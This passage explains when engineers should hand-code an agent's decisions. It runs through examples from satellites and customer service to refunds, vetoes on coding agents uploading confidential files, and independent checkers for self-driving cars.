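Hand-written code is most likely to succeed at making all the high-level choices when an agent faces few situations and engineers understand them well. The satellite is a good example because its thrusters can fail in a limited number of ways, nobody can repair it in orbit, and a mistake could end the mission. A customer-service workflow can also work this way if it handles only a few standard requests and passes the rest to a person.

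For bookings and payments in general, it makes more sense to hand-code only the critical choices. Customers can ask for almost anything, but only a few actions move money or cancel a ticket, and the company sets the rules for those actions. Hand-written code can check identity, ask for consent and choose the refund procedure, while the language model works out what the customer wants.

A veto suits coding agents because their tasks vary widely, and a rule against uploading confidential files stays the same whatever program the agent is writing. Refusing such an upload is usually harmless. The rule does not check whether the program is any good, so developers still need tests.

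A veto also suits driving, but the car needs something safe to do when its plan is refused. Hand-written planners do well enough in simulation to provide that fallback, and perhaps to drive in simple places such as a fenced-off mine. For busy cities, the evidence from working fleets favours a learned driver with an independent check. It is still unclear how much of that check engineers can write by hand and prove correct, since Waymo and Zoox describe what their checkers do but don't offer a formal proof for either one.
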